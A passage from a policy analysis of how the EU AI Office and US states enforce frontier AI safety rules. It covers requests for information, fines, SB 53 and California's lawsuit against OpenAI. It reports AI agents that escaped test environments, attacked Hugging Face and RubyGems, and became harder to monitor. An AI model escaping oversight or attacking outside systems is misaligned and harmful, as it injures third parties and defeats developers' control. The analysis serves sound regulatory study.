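| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | The answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
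| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Depend on the measure |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the developer to reply |

The structured dialogue between the European Commission and a developer resembles the persuasion at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. A written request for information is more threatening than a mine inspector's question. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for a misleading answer. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it. These rules probably make the answers more accurate but less frank.

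Before the AI Office evaluates a model, it has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation with a formal alert, but the European Commission can also investigate a systemic risk without one.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. The list doesn't include Article 55, which contains the safety duties. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore order a developer to supply a missing copyright policy straight away, but it can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It could still restrict the model or fine the developer for breaching the safety duties, so the difference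 may not matter much with a developer that wants to settle.

A developer can settle by offering safeguards during a structured dialogue. The European Commission can make these commitments binding and declare the matter closed, much as competition authorities do when a company offers to change its conduct (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a binding plan in the enforcement pyramid. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

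The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is the same for breaking a safety duty, giving a false answer, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text contains no such limit.) A single maximum makes sense because, if the fine for hiding a violation were much smaller than the fine for the violation itself, a developer with a serious violation to hide would do better to refuse to answer. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

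Opening proceedings starts a case that could end in a fine, but it is not a finding of guilt. The Commission can ask questions, test a model or require changes without opening proceedings. It can also choose whether to open a case. Agence Europe reported that an early draft of amendments to the AI Office's powers, negotiated by EU governments, required the office to open a case on reasonable suspicion, while a later draft only allowed it to. This discretion lets officials be lenient with a developer that cooperates, and it also gives politicians a reason to pressure them.

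In the hypothetical case of the skipped test, the AI Office would have five days before the release. That is enough time for a phone call and perhaps one short request, but the developer would have three weeks just to answer preliminary findings. Unless the danger justified an emergency order, officials would have to rely on the threat of action after the release.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

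Since July 2025, developers have been able to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to help them meet the AI Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". According to Christoph, other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to explain in more detail how they comply. Cooperation in Scholz's game depends on this kind of difference in treatment.

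When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account the developer's commitments under the code. Article 101 does not specify whether these should reduce or increase the fine. A developer that kept most of its commitments would presumably ask for a smaller fine. If a developer promised a test and then skipped it, the Commission might treat the breach as more serious because the developer had signed the code.

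### A year without penalties

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the first year of supervision as "very cooperative". His firm represents model providers, so he saw it from their side.

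Compliance with the duty to publish a training-data summary roughly shows how well this worked, because anyone can check whether a summary exists. The Commission published a template in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral followed with new models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summary for any of them. OpenAI and Google had published very brief descriptions, much as they did before the law applied. In January 2026 the Commission was questioning whether leading developers complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

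Cooperation without penalties worked poorly here, even though the duty mainly involves filling in a form. But a training-data summary may be an unusually hard test, because it could help copyright holders sue the developer. Developers had less to lose by telling the Commission about dangerous incidents, and some did so before it could compel them.

### From private briefings to formal questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations before they told the public. A Commission official disclosed this on 31 July 2026, according to The Indian Express, and said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The Commission could not yet do so, because its enforcement powers began two days later.

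The Commission sent the first formal requests in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reported that they had gone out that week. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late to fit Euractiv's report. That date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend (mentioned in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

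In the requests about safety, the Commission asked developers of advanced models how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

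The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules. These companies had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. The Commission didn't name them, but Arab48 reported that some were Chinese.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv reported that a company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer the second. Article 101 doesn't require this second chance, so the Commission seems to have chosen to offer it.

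### Incidents the Commission learned of from the press

On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel and spoke about agents that had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. She later confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico called this an investigation, but the formal step it described was another request for information.

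Virkkunen also commented on industry warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, AWP reported. She said the warnings might be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her view is reasonable, but if officials treat a frank description of a danger as an argument against release, developers have a reason to describe the dangers of their systems more mildly.

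On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Virkkunen explained to reporters in Lisbon a few days later that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

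A regulator might first read about an incident in a newspaper because the developer hid it, thought the law didn't require a report, or hadn't noticed it. A developer that hid an incident deserves a penalty. If the developer misunderstood the law, the rule should be clearer. If it can't see what its agents are doing, it needs better monitoring, which a fine for late reporting wouldn't provide. The Commission's question about how hard models are to monitor suggests that it took this last possibility seriously.

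### The proceedings reported in December

The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month, although the decision could slip to January.

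A Commission spokesperson, however, told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of early December, it had not announced proceedings against either company.

Even if proceedings open soon, a fine could take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

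### What triggered each step up

The copyright requests closely followed the pattern of responsive regulation, because companies that didn't publish a summary or respond informally got a formal request.

The safety requests had more to do with the start of the Commission's new power to send them than with the summer's incidents. The Commission sent them about three weeks after it gained that power, and it didn't accuse the recipients of anything. In May, Christoph had suggested sending early requests to everyone who had signed the code, so that answering questions would become routine and gaps would show before they became accepted practice. The incidents may have led the Commission to act sooner, but it would probably have asked similar questions without them.

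The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because of harm to outsiders and missing information. Neither company is known to have refused anything. Both had signed the code, briefed the Commission early and answered its questions. If the Commission opens proceedings, the two companies will be the first developers to face them, even though they are among the more forthcoming.

Other developers will notice whom the Commission pursues. Virkkunen told reporters that there had been incidents at other companies too, and she had named Google DeepMind and Meta in October. The Commission has not said whether it sent either company questions about specific incidents, though it may have done so privately. If it did not, Meta, which did not sign the code, would have faced less public scrutiny than OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer might conclude that disclosing an incident causes more trouble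 than keeping quiet.

The Commission would also be making a mistake if it excused the incidents because the companies were open about them. The FAA did something similar when it accepted Southwest's disclosure and let the uninspected aircraft keep flying. The Commission could instead take action against weak containment while promising a smaller fine to any developer that reports an incident before anyone else finds it. Article 101 doesn't list self-reporting among the factors that affect a fine, so developers would probably want a published policy before relying on that promise.

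### When a developer has to report an incident

Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", but this duty is not entirely clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers defined serious incidents for AI systems, meaning set-ups built for some use, and didn't adapt the definition when they added rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

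An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of them. Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI thinks "property" here appears to mean physical objects. In its guidelines, the Commission tries to close the gap by treating a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. The code contains similar wording. The two documents are the best available indication of how the Commission will act, but neither binds a court.

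OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report that incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident. If so, a clearer definition of what must be reported would probably produce more reports than a threat would.

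LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that the reporting duty covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, and to include near misses that reveal a materially greater risk. Developers would then have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, and these are often the most useful for preventing later ones.

Developers could also get more in return for reporting. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can still fine a developer for a violation that the report reveals. LawAI suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation that would protect the reporter from sanctions. In a milder version, the Commission would assume that developers who report all their incidents are acting in good faith, and would monitor them instead of punishing them. It could do this through guidance, without a new law. But the Commission needs another source of information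 to check whether a developer has reported everything, and so far it has relied partly on the press.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The summer's attacks all happened during testing, and OpenAI said it didn't intend to release the main model it had involved in the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the EU market. The Act also contains exemptions for research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have trouble fining anyone for what those models did.

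A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a middle position. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This position may be difficult to defend in court, because a company normally puts a product on the market by offering it to customers, and an agent that escapes and breaks into a server isn't being offered to anyone.

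LawAI describes a narrower argument that OpenAI may have to report the whole attack, including what the unreleased model did. Some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, and developers must report an incident even if their model led to it only indirectly. The argument wouldn't apply to an attack that involved only internal models.

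Some scholars argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply with the rules from the start of its development, even though the Commission cannot enforce them until the model launches. On that view, a developer that skipped a required test during development would be in breach before the Commission could act.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess the risks of both developing and using it. The Commission could therefore treat the escape as evidence of a poor risk assessment and avoid the question of whether an escaped model is "on the market".

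Which reading is correct will affect how much the AI Office has to rely on goodwill. Under the narrow reading, developers could decide for themselves what to tell the office about models they use only internally. OpenAI has published a framework suggesting that it would share some information voluntarily, but it could change its mind. Testing the broad reading in court is also risky, because a defeat would show every developer which of its models are outside the Commission's authority.

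### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

Christoph says that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk is small, and that even fewer outside experts can evaluate such models. He cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The team that enforced the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. Amendments in 2026 also gave the AI Office more work, such as supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model.

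The scientific panel can advise the office, and panel members can carry out evaluations. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its work on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can keep a standing list of independent experts so that it doesn't have to recruit them for each evaluation. Developers can object if they think an expert isn't independent, which protects them from experts with ties to a competitor but could also cause delay.

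Outsiders can also send information to the AI Office. It has opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with model providers, so the engineer in the invented case could report the missing test. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its developer. If a complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, it must let the complainant comment before closing them. This falls well short of the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, since the complainant does not take part in the negotiations. Still, a complainant such as a hospital software company may notice a fault that neither the developer nor the AI Office has seen.

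In November, Uuk's newsletter described an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its questions with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on developers' own declarations.

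The request for verification seems more urgent than the request for escalation. Officials who can't test a model can only compare one of the developer's documents with another. If they start an evaluation without enough time or skill, they may find nothing wrong with a dangerous model, and the developer could then cite the result in its defence. But the letter's signatories also have a point about escalation, because developers will learn not to take the later steps seriously if the Commission never goes beyond questions. An early evaluation of one model, done well, might therefore be more useful than another 30 letters.

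### Objections from developers and from Washington

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Bloomberg reported that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. Help Net Security noted in August that relations between the big American developers and the Commission were already tense, partly because the Commission has pushed for European "tech sovereignty".

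The accusation is hard to test because most frontier developers are American, so even fair enforcement would fall mainly on American companies. The requests to Chinese companies are evidence against it. The Commission could answer it more fully by publishing which companies received each kind of request and why, though that might embarrass companies that had done nothing wrong.

American opposition also affects whether developers believe the Commission's threats. A company that expects Washington to get a case dropped has less reason to settle, whatever the maximum fine. This may be changing. Uuk's newsletter summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Virkkunen is pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A global agreement would weaken the complaint that Europe is singling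 out American firms, but the Commission might be tempted to delay a difficult case while it negotiates.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the planned proceedings. If the Commission does fine them, they will probably argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing. They could also say, with some justification, that the Commission is punishing them for accidents they disclosed themselves.

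A developer can also respond to strict enforcement by releasing its models later in Europe, or not at all. The Commission would then lose much of its influence over the company, because it can't withdraw a model from a market where it isn't sold. The developer's agents could still attack European companies, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a server in Paris even if the model was never sold in Europe.

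## How American states and federal agencies enforce safety commitments

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish what they will do about catastrophic risks and penalizes them if they don't follow through. Unlike the European Commission, no American state can test a model itself. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no case under it appears to have become public by early December. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, the title page of his complaint cited much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

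### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally, but the company chooses the thresholds and the tests.

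The company must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework when it releases a new model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer does any of these things:

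- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework

If the developer in the invented case had promised the hacking test in its framework, releasing the model without it would look like a violation. But the test would cost $200 million in delayed sales, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Skipping the test would save the company money even if the state caught every violation. Bonta could argue that one skipped test involved several violations, for example if the company also claimed in its release documents to have followed its framework. He would need 200 violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the cost of the delay.

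The developer could also argue that its promise about the hacking test isn't part of the framework that the law enforces. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, and only if the foreseeable result is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The hacking test instead measures how much a model helps a human amateur.

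California legislators considered a stronger version of SB 53 than the one they enacted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to design a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but the enacted law does not require them. California Assembly staff explained that the audits would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

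### What the state hears about, and from whom

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

The definition is narrow, because under another late amendment some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

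OpenAI asked California to widen the law in August 2026. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget called this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, although the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. OpenAI might have been sincere, but it would also have known that an industry-wide rule would bind its competitors.

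Employees are California's other main source of information about developers. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

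The engineer in the invented case would probably qualify for this protection if he went to the attorney general, a federal authority or his manager. He wouldn't qualify under SB 53 for telling the evaluator, because the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people he may safely talk to. The law doesn't protect the evaluator either, since legislators removed contractors from the bill. A short amendment could fix both problems, and it would help an embedded evaluator more than a larger fine would.

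### How New York and Illinois differ

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the California law closely but require faster reporting and set higher penalties for repeat violations.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 or 2028 |
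| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The increase in the penalty from $1 million to $3 million is a small enforcement pyramid, but the higher penalty is only 1.5% of what the delay would cost in the hypothetical case. The Illinois audit matters more because an auditor will look for broken promises, while California and New York will rely on the developer's documents, incident reports and staff to reveal them.

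### Why developers may promise less

All three laws make it riskier to write a precise promise than a vague one. One developer might promise to run a named hacking test on every new model and to hold back any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts, while a rival promises only to assess cyber risks "as appropriate" before major releases. If both skip the test, the first developer has a legal problem because it broke its framework, even though it made the stronger promise. The second can probably argue that it didn't break its own.

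A $1 million penalty gives a developer little reason to rewrite its safety framework, but the threat of a lawsuit for deception may give it more. Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that he would have had less to quote if OpenAI had said less.

There is little evidence so far that developers have weakened their frameworks for this reason. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition, which is enough to explain the decision.

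Like the Illinois law, SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to a framework. A literal reading would let managers in the hypothetical case delete the promise on Monday, release the model on Friday and publish the new framework the following month. Bonta could argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it. The legislature could settle the question by applying a weaker promise only to models whose testing starts after the company publishes that promise.

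Minimum standards for content would reduce the incentive further. SB 53 requires companies to cover ten headings, so they can't omit loss of control, but they can still write almost nothing of substance about it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a regulator set minimum standards for what goes under each heading. The regulator would review the standards regularly and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

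Under such a ratchet, if one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator can require it of everybody at the next review. A developer might then keep quiet about a new safeguard it finds expensive, much as Scholz's firms held back when an agency used their cooperation to demand more. It would want the regulator to know about a cheap one, because rivals would have to catch up. So the ratchet probably encourages disclosure of safeguards that are cheap for the leading company, which may not be the ones that protect the public most.

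Comparing developers publicly is easier to arrange, since their frameworks are already published. Researchers can score them side by side, and a developer that deletes a promise has to publish its justification. But Stelling and colleagues' low scores don't seem to have embarrassed any developer into improving quickly. Comparison would probably work better if large customers used the scores to choose suppliers.

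The remaining option is for outsiders to judge whether a framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let private firms check compliance but have the government judge whether the frameworks are adequate, because it sees how much risk the public should bear as a policy choice. Judging adequacy would be harder than checking compliance. But current laws reward frameworks that commit their developers to nothing, and even a crude review could catch those.

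### Letting developers choose a private overseer

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to set standards for frontier developers and certify those that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a bill introduced in California that year, proposed a similar system in which the attorney general would approve the private bodies. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed a state register of auditors where people could also report an auditor's misconduct.

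Private bodies can pay salaries that attract people who understand frontier models, and they can rewrite a test in weeks. If several of them compete, a developer can leave an incompetent one. But developers could also shop for a lenient one, and a body that asks hard questions would then lose clients, as happened to the honest auditors in Gujarat. The government could revoke a lenient body's licence, but it would first have to discover the leniency, which would require some of the expertise it had hoped not to need.

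Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes several ways to keep developers from shopping for lenient verifiers. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. At first the government would do all the examining. Private verifiers would join only after officials certified that there were enough competent ones. In the last phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, and any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

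The second verifier could make a large difference. If the chosen verifier misses 80% of violations and the assigned one misses 30%, only 24% would get past both, provided their mistakes are independent. They might not be, since both verifiers would probably rely on the same records from the developer.

The cap on revenue is harder to apply. A verifier that worked only for six frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its revenue from each one. A cap below that would force it to find other business, while a higher cap would leave it quite dependent on those developers. The plan also denies verifiers immunity from negligence claims once the public relies mainly on their work, and it doesn't protect developers that pass verification from liability. Ball's proposal offers that protection to persuade developers to join, but Americans for Responsible Innovation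 doesn't need it because its scheme would be compulsory.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Around the end of the month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered its other security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

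In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, and that it broke its internal policies while assuring the public that testing was strictly controlled. No court has ruled on these allegations.

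OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

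Bonta and OpenAI disagree about whether the company cooperated. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He put the number in the complaint, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him describing the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Developers might now hesitate to tell regulators how many failures they have recorded.

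But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe those incidents in detail. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, he escalated because the company stopped cooperating, as responsive regulation recommends. He could make this clearer to other developers by saying what OpenAI could have handed over to avoid the lawsuit. A lawsuit also lets him get documents under a court's supervision, which matters because the state has no right to inspect a developer.

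The money at stake is hard to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and he has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the two would owe a total of $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

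An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any of these sums, because the company couldn't pay to avoid it. But the order would cover only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide what counts as a secure test environment, probably with advice from experts each side had hired. A settlement with deadlines for corrections and an outside monitor would be quicker and would resemble the binding plan in the enforcement pyramid.

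When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed an agreement binding the company to security commitments that included an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Politico report. If the summary is right, California obtained a more specific promise by bargaining over the restructuring than through SB 53. California can't count on having that leverage with every developer.

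California also has a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. Those based in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence against regulatory capture.

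### Private lawsuits, other states and the FTC

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but in November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law that Bonta used. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order instead of money. The case may fail early, because private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

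The groups quote the companies' own warnings as evidence against them, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes very badly and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could hardly have left out the insurance warning. Amodei's estimate was voluntary, and lawyers may advise chief executives against giving such estimates in interviews in future.

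Other states have concentrated on harm to users. Florida's lawsuit accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over chatbots when California filed its case, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. These cases have identifiable victims, so they are less likely to fall into Parker's compliance trap than a fine for a missing test. They also give the states practice at enforcement. Bonta has been adding technical staff through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

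The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating leading AI developers. It can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could pursue a broken safety pledge even if no AI law covers it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can negotiate or win an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks that order, as it did when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. An FTC order could turn a voluntary pledge into a binding one, but it would do little to punish the original breach. Because this approach relies on showing deception, it would, like Bonta's case, have little force against a company that makes no safety claims.

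### A federal plan to examine and punish

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, but several groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published plans for one. The plan Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026 is unusually specific about who would examine and punish developers. Government staff would examine every developer that had trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Private verifiers might later help with examinations, but only the government could impose penalties.

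Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates the plan with a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve federal examiners work there permanently, like the teams at large banks. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally, and a separate federal team has 30 days to test the model. Unicorn's own tests had placed the model just short of a hacking threshold, but the federal team finds that the model has crossed it. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Unicorn's own framework bars it from using the model in the meantime. The matter takes a few weeks and never becomes public.

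In this story, as under SB 53, the government enforces the developer's own promise. But here a regulator first approved the framework, so Unicorn couldn't have set the threshold absurdly high. The story also makes the examiners' job easy. Unicorn never hides a result, sues or asks a senator to intervene, and the public has no way to check whether the examiners were too lenient.

This plan would handle the hypothetical case of the skipped test fairly well. The resident examiners would probably know weeks beforehand that the test was late, and the release would have to wait. The plan's emergency powers would be much less useful. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would want substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which a missing test result doesn't provide. The government would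 therefore rely mainly on the ordinary rule that a developer must stop while a dispute about its safeguards continues.

The plan is less clear about whether engineers would talk. Under it, no developer would face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone", and companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith would be protected. Neither protection would cover the skipped test itself. If the engineer tells a resident examiner about the test, and the examiner's department can fine his employer, he is in much the same position as a pilot who confesses to the FAA. The plan allows Congress to put all the functions in one department or divide them among several. Dividing them would let the examiners offer something closer to NASA's arrangement with pilots, but would cause some delay when they found a real danger.

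Where federal and state rules overlapped, a developer that met a federal requirement would automatically satisfy any state requirement that covered the same conduct and was no stricter. States could still demand more. California's SB 53 already applies a narrower version of this approach to incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services can accept an equally strict federal reporting rule as a substitute, and a developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it violates California law.

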